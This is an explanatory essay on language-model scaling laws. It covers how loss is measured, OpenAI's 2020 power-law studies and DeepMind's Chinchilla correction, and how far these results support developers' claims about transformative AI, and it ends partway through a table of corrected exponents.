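# What AI Developers' Own Scaling-Law Research Tests and Does Not Test

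## What a scaling law measures and what is claimed to follow from it

In AI research, a scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of data it learned from and the computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a pattern, made famous by OpenAI researchers in 2020, in which a model's errors in predicting text shrink smoothly as training computation increases. The curve is simple enough to extend to models that nobody has built yet.

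Developers (companies that train large general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance) use such curves to plan their training. Some of their leaders also cite the curves as a reason to expect that AI will transform the economy. But the curves describe errors in predicting text, and the argument from those errors to economic change has several steps.

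### Language models and loss

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is usually a word or part of a word, so "unpredictable" might be split into "un", "predict" and "able". Today's models are neural networks, which compute these probabilities using a great many adjustable numbers called parameters (N). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a "large" language model by its number of parameters.

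Training sets the parameters. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens the process to autocomplete: the network reads a text word by word and assigns probabilities to the next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the actual next word would get a higher probability in similar contexts. Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^19 operations. Researchers call this stage pretraining. Developers usually train the model further afterwards, on human demonstrations or by rewarding good answers, so that it follows an instruction instead of continuing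 the text.

Loss, in full cross-entropy loss, measures how badly a model predicts. A researcher takes text that was not in the training data, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose the text begins "The cat sat on the" and the next token is "mat". A model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.25 incurs a loss of 1.39 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that gave it 0.5 incurs 0.69. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The model's loss is the average over all T tokens of the test text, which Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, writes in essentially this form:

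L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A lower loss means better predictions. An average loss of 1.39 nats is equivalent to guessing among four equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.69 nats to guessing between two.

The average gives every token the same weight, so a comma counts as much as the last digit of a calculation. In a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, the answer may be a single token. If a better model raises the probability of that token from 0.01 to 0.9 and predicts everything else as before, the average loss on the text falls by only 0.0045 nats. That drop would hardly show on a graph, even though the original model almost never gives the right answer and the better one usually does. Loss can also fall visibly because a model has become better at predicting punctuation and stock phrases.

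### Power laws and straight lines

Two quantities follow a power law when one is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent. The simplest version for loss L and training compute C is L = a × C^(−b), where researchers estimate the constants a and b from experiments. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b log C. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, this is a straight line with slope −b. Researchers extrapolate by extending a line fitted only to smaller models to predict a large model's result.

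Each step along the line takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Suppose b is 0.05 and a small model has a loss of 4.00. Ten times the compute brings the loss to 3.57, a hundred times to 3.18, and a thousand times to 2.83. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) describes the laws as making progress predictable despite diminishing returns. Both the predictability and the diminishing returns matter to a company deciding how much to spend.

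The line also can't continue forever, because text is partly unpredictable. No model, however large, can reliably predict which name a novelist will pick for a new character. Many fitted formulas therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss, which the total loss approaches but never falls below. In these formulas, only the loss above that constant follows a straight line, and the plot of the total loss gradually flattens.

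### Why developers fit the curves

Large training runs are expensive, and a company can afford very few failures. Scaling laws let researchers use small models to make choices about large ones, such as how large a model to train on a given budget. Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic when he wrote his survey, calls precise prediction of this kind unusual in the history of software. He also calls it "a powerful tool for driving investment", because a research team can propose a project costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it will produce an economically valuable system. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the company's founders developed scaling laws in 2019 while at OpenAI, and these "provided a justification for the expenditure" on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

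The sums have since grown considerably. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Compute on that scale serves customers as well as training, so the figure does not measure confidence in a single scaling curve. Still, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, calls the rule that a bigger model with more compute gets better "the foundation of the entire AI industry", though it goes on to complicate that rule.

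Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, point out that researchers who fit scaling laws differ in the equation they use, how they train the small models and how they find the equation's constants, and that any of these choices can change the conclusion. Earlier studies disagreed, for example, about how many training tokens to use per parameter.

Bowman writes that scaling laws generally predict only pretraining loss. Loss correlates with a model's average usefulness across many practical tasks, but researchers mostly cannot use it to predict when a particular skill will appear. He describes a company that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box" because it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities without knowing which ones.

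### What developers say follows

The companies' public statements go beyond loss. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. He added that the scaling laws behind this are "accurate over many orders of magnitude". Altman refers to intelligence instead of loss. His description has some support in the example above, where each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by a similar amount (0.43, 0.39, 0.35), roughly as a logarithm would. But this supports his claim only if a gain in intelligence means a fall in loss.

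Altman connects intelligence to the economy in a separate observation, that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If each added unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources but only doubles the value, the investment soon stops paying off. Value has to grow at least tenfold per unit to keep up, and super-exponential growth eventually reaches that rate. Altman gives no measurement of super-exponential value, though he supports his remaining observation, about falling prices, with a drop of about 150-fold in the price per token between early 2023 and mid-2024.

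Anthropic's 2023 statement takes the same step in different words. The company wrote that research on scaling laws "demonstrates that more computation leads to general improvements in capabilities". From there it went on to say that AI systems may equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade, and that most or all knowledge work could be automated. It also argued from experience that possible obstacles seen in 2019, such as logical reasoning, had since been overcome.

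A footnote to the same statement explains the reasoning. Anthropic estimated that compute had increased about 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and another 50-fold to the best models of 2023, and it expected a further increase of roughly 1,000-fold over the next five years. If the scaling laws held, the resulting jump in ability would be larger than the earlier ones, and it "feels to many of us" as if such a jump could bring human-level performance across most tasks. Anthropic called this informed intuition, acknowledged that the method was imperfect, and said that most of its internal disagreement was about this step. It concluded that broadly human-level AI within a decade was more than 10% likely. Anthropic thus based its compute forecast on trends in computing costs and spending, and the scaling laws gave it a reason to expect better models from the added compute. It relied on the judgment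 of people who knew the models to estimate how much better they would be at actual tasks.

By 2026 the headline claim no longer included that caveat. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". If they continue for a year or two longer, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he thinks "it stands to reason" that such systems could bring extremely rapid economic growth. He also offers more direct evidence, that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That progress is striking, but it is not a scaling-law result, because data, algorithms and training methods changed over those years along with compute.

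Altman says that intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources, and Amodei says that capabilities grow exponentially. Both can appeal to the same research because neither intelligence nor capability has an agreed unit, so relabeling the scale can turn a logarithm into a straight line or an exponential. Loss does have a unit, and its fitted curves show neither pattern continuing indefinitely, because loss cannot fall below its floor.

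### Transformative AI and the four links

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose 2016 definition also included effects comparable to the agricultural revolution or larger than either. It does not require a system to think like a person or match one at everything. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared Karnofsky's definition with later ones, such as AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and found all of them ambiguous. Even the comparison with the industrial revolution does not specify what would count as comparable. In their own analysis, they looked for changes that are practically irreversible and placed electricity below the industrial revolution.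 A profitable product, or even a new industry, would not be enough to meet that standard.

The argument from scaling laws to transformative AI has four links:

1. Compute to loss: more training compute lowers a model's loss.
2. Loss to benchmarks: lower loss brings higher scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks.
3. Benchmarks to real work: models with higher scores do more, or better, of the work that people need done.
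4. Real work to economy-wide change: that work adds up to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Each link can hold even if the next one fails. Loss is an average, so it can improve without an improvement in the skill that a benchmark tests. Benchmark questions are usually complete and have checkable answers, whereas an employee often has to find out what the problem is, get information from colleagues and deal with the consequences of mistakes. A tool that does real work well may still change the economy slowly. If a task accounts for 30% of a product's cost and AI made that task free, the product would become at most 30% cheaper until its makers reorganised everything else. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that broad technologies of this kind often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions.

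Amodei is confident in the scaling laws but separates the last link from the others. According to SmarterX's summary of his early-2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he placed the real uncertainty in how AI will spread through the economy, not in what it will be able to do. The scaling laws do not address how AI will spread.

### What counts as a test of a link

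A test of a link needs a measured outcome at the far end of it, a prediction that could have failed, and a report of the result whichever way it came out. With invented figures, suitable predictions might look like this:

| Link | Outcome to measure | A prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss | Loss on text kept out of training | With 100 times the compute, loss will be between 2.08 and 2.12 nats |
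| Loss to benchmarks | Score on a named exam | A model with that loss will answer 70 to 75% of the questions correctly |
| Benchmarks to real work | Time, cost or quality of work that somebody needed | Programmers using the higher-scoring model will finish their own tasks 20% sooner than those using the lower-scoring one |
| Real work to economy-wide change | Output or productivity across a whole economy | Once half of all firms use such models, national productivity growth will double within five years |

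A good fit to existing data is some evidence for a scaling law, but an accurate numerical prediction made before a model is trained is much better evidence. A researcher who already has every data point can keep adjusting the formula until it fits, and the freedom that Li and colleagues describe allows many such adjustments.

The test also has to vary the loss. If one excellent model does a job well, we know it can do the job, but we don't know that lower loss was the reason, because the developer may also have changed the data or the later stages of training.

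Outsiders see only what companies choose to release. If a developer publishes its correct forecasts but not its failed ones, readers cannot tell whether the scaling law is reliable or the developer was lucky. Publishing both is a demanding requirement for a commercial laboratory. Anthropic, for example, wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish its research on making models more capable.

A study can also skip a link. Researchers could give workers models trained with different amounts of compute and measure how long the work takes, without looking at loss or benchmarks. If economic statistics one day show a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, researchers won't need loss curves to establish that it happened. The intermediate links matter to anyone who wants to forecast such a change, or spend money based on the forecast, before the statistics are available.

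## Curves fitted to loss: OpenAI's 2020 studies

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill reported that language systems improve steadily with more data, and in 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues found that the error of modern neural networks also falls predictably as data grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) extended this work to Transformers, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its ten authors, most of them at OpenAI, included Amodei, who is now at Anthropic.

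The team trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts leave out the embeddings, tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. The training text, WebText2, came from 20.3 million web pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three points from other users. It contained about 23 billion tokens, and the team set aside 660 million of them for testing. To see what happens when text is scarce, the team also trained models on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

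They mainly measured loss on the test text, averaged over 1,024-token passages, and did not give the models any exams or tasks. They often call this loss "performance", so their finding that performance improves smoothly with scale is about predicting web text.

### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one formula each for parameters (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C):

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

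L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Compute is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Each formula applies only when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. With plenty of data and training time, for example, the size formula gives a loss of about 4.0 nats for a model with a million parameters and 2.4 nats for one with a billion. The exponents determine how fast loss falls, while the large constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

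| Quantity increased | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

The compute exponent, 0.05, is the one from the earlier worked example. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes k times the compute, where k^0.05 = 2, so k is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

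Theorists had expected loss to fall much faster as data increased. According to Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review*, earlier analyses often predicted a data exponent of 1 or 1/2. With an exponent of 1/2, four times the data would halve the part of the loss above its floor.

The compute formula is partly an estimate. The team trained nearly all its models with the same batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments of its parameters). It knew that smaller batches would have used less compute, so it estimated the minimum compute needed for each result. Without this correction the exponent was 0.057, but the researchers recommended the corrected version for predictions. As a check, they derived the compute exponent from a separate formula for how loss falls during training, and got 0.054. The formulas therefore roughly agree, though all came from the same set of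 experiments.

GPT-3 provided a harder test of the January formula. OpenAI announced the model in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the January study. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) reports that training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days and that the curves had continued as forecast. At that level of compute, the January formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) includes a later curve for the GPT-3 models, which gives 1.73. The comparison is rough, because the GPT-3 models learned from different text and read passages twice as long. The January paper also hadn't given a figure for GPT-3 in advance. Even so, a formula fitted to much smaller models came within a few hundredths of a nat, which is good evidence for the link from compute to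 loss.

### Model shape and unfamiliar text

Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a given number of parameters, a model's loss depended little on whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but did worse on later tokens, where a model can use more of the preceding text.

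The researchers also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a general collection of web pages. Loss on these texts was slightly higher than on WebText2 but fell in parallel with it. A model's loss on WebText2 predicted its loss on the other texts almost regardless of how long it had trained. The trend therefore extended beyond the pages in WebText2, which Reddit users had liked. This strengthens the evidence linking compute to loss, but the comparison measured only loss, so it doesn't test what lower loss leads to.

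Identical models also end up with slightly different losses by chance, because training starts from random numbers. The team estimated this variation at roughly 0.02 nats. A change as small as the 0.0045 nats in the earlier mathematics example would be indistinguishable from chance variation between two training runs.

### Missing theory and a predicted breakdown

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues write that they lack a solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and that this makes it difficult to know when to trust the laws. They also write that their formulas fit poorly on the smallest datasets and that they may have failed to tune an important training setting.

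Theorists have since proposed different explanations for the scaling laws. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes them to the network, arguing that features interfere with one another because a model has to represent many more of them than its width allows, and that wider models have less interference. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes the laws to the data, arguing that natural datasets contain increasingly rare patterns whose frequencies follow a power law. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, from the same blog, describes models learning common patterns first and rarer, more complex ones later. If that is right, a pattern learned late in training contributes little to average loss because it seldom occurs, however useful it may be when it does.

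The January paper's authors also pointed out a contradiction in their results. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, so that ten times the compute would be used to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. (This advice was wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, traced the error to how the team had counted compute and tuned its training runs.) According to the compute formula, the tenfold increase lowers loss by 11%, but the data formula allows a fall of only 6 or 7% from doubling the data. If both trends continue, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows.

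The curves cross at around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 10^4 petaflop/s-days, where the loss is about 1.7 nats. At least one of the laws has to fail by then. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and described the crossing as still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 used more than a third of the compute at the crossing and had about a sixth of the parameters.

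They conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a Transformer has learned all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in image models and suggested a more ordinary explanation. They proposed that larger models learn more efficiently from each token until they reach maximum efficiency, after which the compute curve bends to follow the data curve. They also found that the forecast was fragile, because changing the exponent for the best model size by 5% moved the crossing a long way. According to a comment on the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, later scaling laws apparently resolve the contradiction.

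### The question about language tasks

Kaplan and colleagues ran no experiment on whether a further fall in loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks", but wrote in their discussion that it would be important to investigate. They suspected that smooth curves could hide abrupt changes in ability, and compared loss to a country's total output, which can rise steadily without any indication of which technologies are behind the growth. The comparison leaves room for large gains in ability, but it also means that nobody can infer particular abilities from the loss curve.

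GPT-3's results on language tasks began to fill the gap a few months later, but researchers have not settled how far loss can predict such results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, report that some studies find clear trends in task scores, while others find skills that appear suddenly or get worse with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the difficulty of prediction to averaging loss across tokens, because two models with the same average may be improving on quite different tokens. It proposes giving a neural network the losses on individual tokens and having it forecast the task score. The paper also argues that no simple formula fits the behavior of every task.

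### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues, many of them from the January team, tested whether the same pattern appears outside language. They trained Transformers to predict images, video clips, pairs of images and captions, and answers to mathematics problems. A Transformer can predict an image much as it predicts text, by treating the pixels' color values as a sequence of tokens.

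The January formulas had no floor. The new study added one, the irreducible loss:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of compute, L∞ is the floor, and x₀ and α are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each kind of data. The second term, the reducible loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The formula fitted the different kinds of data well, though α varied. For compute, α was 0.19 for images of 8 × 8 pixels, 0.10 for images of 32 × 32 and 0.14 for video. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 40 times the compute for the 8 × 8 images and about 1,000 times for the 32 × 32 images.

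For the 8 × 8 images, the estimated floor was 602 nats per image, and models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it, so they were close to perfect at predicting these images. The researchers could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the floor for text, even with the GPT-3 results, and the language formula in their table has no term for it (L∞).

The researchers also checked whether the average loss masked different trends in individual examples. For nearly all of a thousand randomly chosen images, the loss followed the same kind of curve as the average. A quick look at random text sequences suggested the same. This makes it less likely that the smooth average comes merely from combining many irregular curves, at least for whole images and passages. This conclusion does not extend to single tokens.

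### An early test on ImageNet

The study's most important test of how loss relates to benchmark performance used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs long used to compare image-recognition systems. Henighan and colleagues took models that had learned to predict 32 × 32 images, replaced the final layer with one that chooses a category, and trained them further on shrunken ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes only on classification, starting from random parameter values.

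Learning to predict images before learning to classify them made almost no difference to the smallest models. It helped larger models greatly, and their classification error rate fell with size along a power law. The error rate kept falling well past 10 million parameters, where the loss on image prediction seemed to be levelling off near its floor. The researchers concluded that much of the meaningful information in an image lies in the "last few bits" above the irreducible loss. They also mentioned the alternative possibility that learning to predict images simply keeps a large model from memorizing its classification examples.

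This experiment did test whether models that predict better also score better, using an outcome other than prediction loss and a wide range of model sizes. It was only a partial test because the models predicted pixels rather than text, each had extra training on the task it was scored on, and the researchers fitted the trend after seeing the scores instead of forecasting them.

The result also makes loss harder to use. The total prediction loss flattened while the reducible loss kept falling, so someone watching only the total might have concluded that larger models were no longer worth building. Seeing the continued fall requires knowing the floor accurately, and the team did not know it accurately for language.

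The mathematics experiments connect loss to scores more directly. The team used a program that generates school-style problems, from arithmetic to calculus, at adjustable levels of difficulty. They trained models on levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on problems harder than any they had trained on, but only because they had reached a lower training loss. At the same training loss, small and large models had nearly the same accuracy at each level. Loss tracked ability well here, probably in part because the researchers measured it only on the tokens of the answers, so other tokens didn't dilute the average.

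In two types of probability problem, however, some larger models had a worse loss than smaller ones but answered more questions correctly. This can happen when a model is very confident in its few wrong answers. The researchers reported this, and left both problem types out of their main curves because the high losses would have dominated the curves.

An appendix adds two examples from the GPT-3 family. When OpenAI's researchers asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models assigned more probability to small numbers near those in the question, somewhat larger models to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest assigned a high probability to 24. Mid-sized models gave George Washington as both the first and the second president of the United States, and only larger ones distinguished the two questions. In both cases, the probability of the right answer rose smoothly, though the most probable answer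 changed abruptly. But one multiplication problem and one pair of history questions are too few to establish a rule.

The paper ends by tentatively answering the question raised in January. The authors wrote that their results suggest that trends in loss "translate into advantages in practical capabilities". They supported this with classification scores, mathematics scores and GPT-3's results, none of which measured performance on work that somebody needed done.

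### How much is a small fall in loss worth?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the January laws describe very poor returns. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organization Forethought, he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles accuracy. The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as about the 11th power, and the number of parameters as about the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it required grew that fast. Ord adds that this is hard to see in the graphs because both axes are logarithmic and stretched so that the line runs from corner to corner. On the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold.

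Kaplan and colleagues would not dispute the arithmetic, since they had written that power laws bring diminishing returns, but the choice of scale is open to dispute. A loss of 6 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 400 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to guessing among about 20. The same millionfold increase in compute can therefore be described as halving the model's error or as reducing its uncertainty twentyfold, and neither number measures how much more useful the model has become.

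The January paper also contains an argument that anticipates Ord's. If researchers attached a string of random tokens to every test passage, no model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount. Every improvement would then look smaller in percentage terms, although the models had not changed. The paper concludes that distance from the floor is a better measure than total loss, and that even a small reduction in this distance might bring a large gain in quality. If the floor for text were 1.7 nats, a fall in loss from 2.1 to 1.9 nats would reduce the total by only about 10% but halve the distance from the floor.

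The ImageNet result is some evidence for this view. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives a reason to expect something similar in language: the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem. The argument is plausible, but the January study had neither a reliable floor nor a task score to check it against.

It also has an uncomfortable implication, which the blogger nostalgebraist drew out in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). If most of the abilities people want lie in the last sliver of loss, reaching them could take far more compute than anyone will ever have, and the final improvements might be too small to detect without enormous test sets. According to the fits of Henighan and colleagues, coming within one nat per image of the loss floor takes roughly 2,000 petaflop/s-days for 8 × 8 images and about 3 × 10^26 for 32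 × 32 images. Useful classification took far less compute, so much of what matters, at least for that task, must come before the loss gets that close to the floor.

Ord acknowledges that the practical benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. A company could rationally pay for a very expensive improvement if it opened a large enough market, and in 2020 there was plenty of room to spend more. He is less impressed by better algorithms. By the estimates he cites, they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but they leave the exponent unchanged, so each further gain still takes the same multiple of compute.

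*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, accepts that returns are poor but doubts that progress is about to stop. It notes that developers have twice found new ways to use compute when the old ones became uneconomical, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together multiply effective compute by ten about every 1.6 years, even if spending stays level as a share of the economy. The post therefore expects "continued immense growth in capabilities". Under the January formula, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, so the forecast depends on an 11% reduction in loss producing a large gain in capabilities.

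## Equal-compute training runs: DeepMind's Chinchilla correction

The 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues gave advice on how to divide a training budget that proved wrong. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), a review of the research, describes this division as the core of the subject. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27.

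Developers built their models largely in line with this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, as the smaller GPT-3 had been. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, then tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and that the largest models of the day were far too big for the compute used to train them.

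### Three estimates of the best model size

The team estimated the best split in three ways, partly to see whether the answer depended on the method.

One estimate came from curves of loss against compute used during training. The researchers trained a range of model sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, four times each, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens processed so far. They then fitted power laws to both quantities as functions of compute and got an exponent of 0.50 for each.

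For another estimate, the researchers chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each, using less text for the larger models so that every run within a budget used the same compute. For each budget, the final losses form a valley when plotted against model size. Loss rises on either side of the lowest point because smaller models lack the capacity to make full use of their training text and larger ones were trained on too little of it. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. They then fitted power laws to the nine results to estimate how the best model size and amount of training text grow with compute. The exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for training text.

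For the remaining estimate, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because this formula includes both model size and the amount of training text, it avoids the contradiction in the 2020 laws. A model trained on D tokens cannot have a loss below E + B/D^β, however large it is.

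The best split follows from a small trade. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the text by 1% to stay within budget. The larger model saves about 1% of α × A/N^α, and the lost text costs about 1% of β × B/D^β. At the best size neither direction helps, so the two must be equal:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best amount of training text that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The exponents were 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for text.

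| Estimate | Size exponent | Text exponent | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times the size, 3.5 times the text |
| DeepMind, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times each |
| DeepMind, equal-compute runs | 0.49 | 0.51 | 10 times each |
| DeepMind, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8 times the size, 12 times the text |

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the equal-compute analysis on a general collection of web text and on computer code, and got similar results. For the compute used to train Gopher, their estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. They also estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would make sense only with more than 200 times that compute.

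### Chinchilla and Gopher

The team then trained a model at the upper end of that range. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. The researchers count its training compute as equal to Gopher's, though the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives Chinchilla about 17% more. Putting both models into the published formula shows where the improvement should come from:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
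|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total, in nats | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises the loss by about 0.03 nats, and more than quadrupling the training text lowers it by about 0.09. The net reduction is a little under 0.06 nats, which is less than 3% of Gopher's total loss but almost a fifth of the gap between Gopher's loss and the irreducible loss.

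Chinchilla outscored Gopher by much more than one might expect from these numbers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects where random guessing would average 25%, Gopher averaged 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and deliberately varied collection, Gopher averaged 54.4% and Chinchilla 65.1%. Chinchilla also scored almost 11 points higher on reading-comprehension questions from high-school exams and 7 points higher on factual questions answered from memory.

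Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven. Both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four BIG-bench tasks, including detecting dark humor. Each model also wrote 25,000 passages without a prompt, and an automatic classifier rated the two sets about equally toxic.

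The formula predicts only loss, so these benchmark results could not have been derived from it. A 0.06-nat drop in loss accompanied a gain of 10.7 points on one benchmark, 7.6 on another and none on a third. Hoffmann and colleagues did predict before training that the smaller model would perform better, and an expensive training run could have proved them wrong. But they did not forecast how much any score would rise. The numerical forecasts they mention came from 73 people in a forecasting competition, who on average expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, a mark Chinchilla passed in 2022.

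The comparison is especially useful for testing whether lower loss brings higher scores because both models used about the same compute, so extra compute does not explain Chinchilla's higher scores. But lower loss is not the only possible explanation. DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the mix of training text, and how it split text into tokens, and it found the new tokenization helpful for mathematics and chemistry. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, which contained more of the facts a quiz might ask for and perhaps some of the test material itself. The researchers warned that test material in the training text could affect their loss measurements, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench.

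The experiment also compared only two models, and the team acknowledged that it had no comparable runs at intermediate scales. The results support the claim that better prediction and better average scores go together at this scale, but two points are too few to establish how much scores improve as loss falls.

### Why the two companies disagreed

OpenAI and DeepMind both fitted power laws to training runs of similar networks, but their advice for large budgets differed greatly. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, explained the difference. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warmup) and then lower it, because smaller adjustments toward the end reduce the loss further. OpenAI's 2020 team lowered it over about 130 billion tokens for every model and used losses measured along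 the way to estimate the results of shorter runs. A model halfway through such a schedule has a worse loss than one whose schedule ends there, so short training runs looked less effective than they were. The DeepMind team also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of its own had more than 500 million.

The learning-rate explanation was mostly wrong, though it was plausible and apparently the only one in the literature for two years. Porian and colleagues, who are academic researchers, rebuilt the 2020 experiment with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected the suspected faults one after another. They analyzed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change, with earlier corrections to the compute count and the warmup left in place.

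| Change to the 2020 procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
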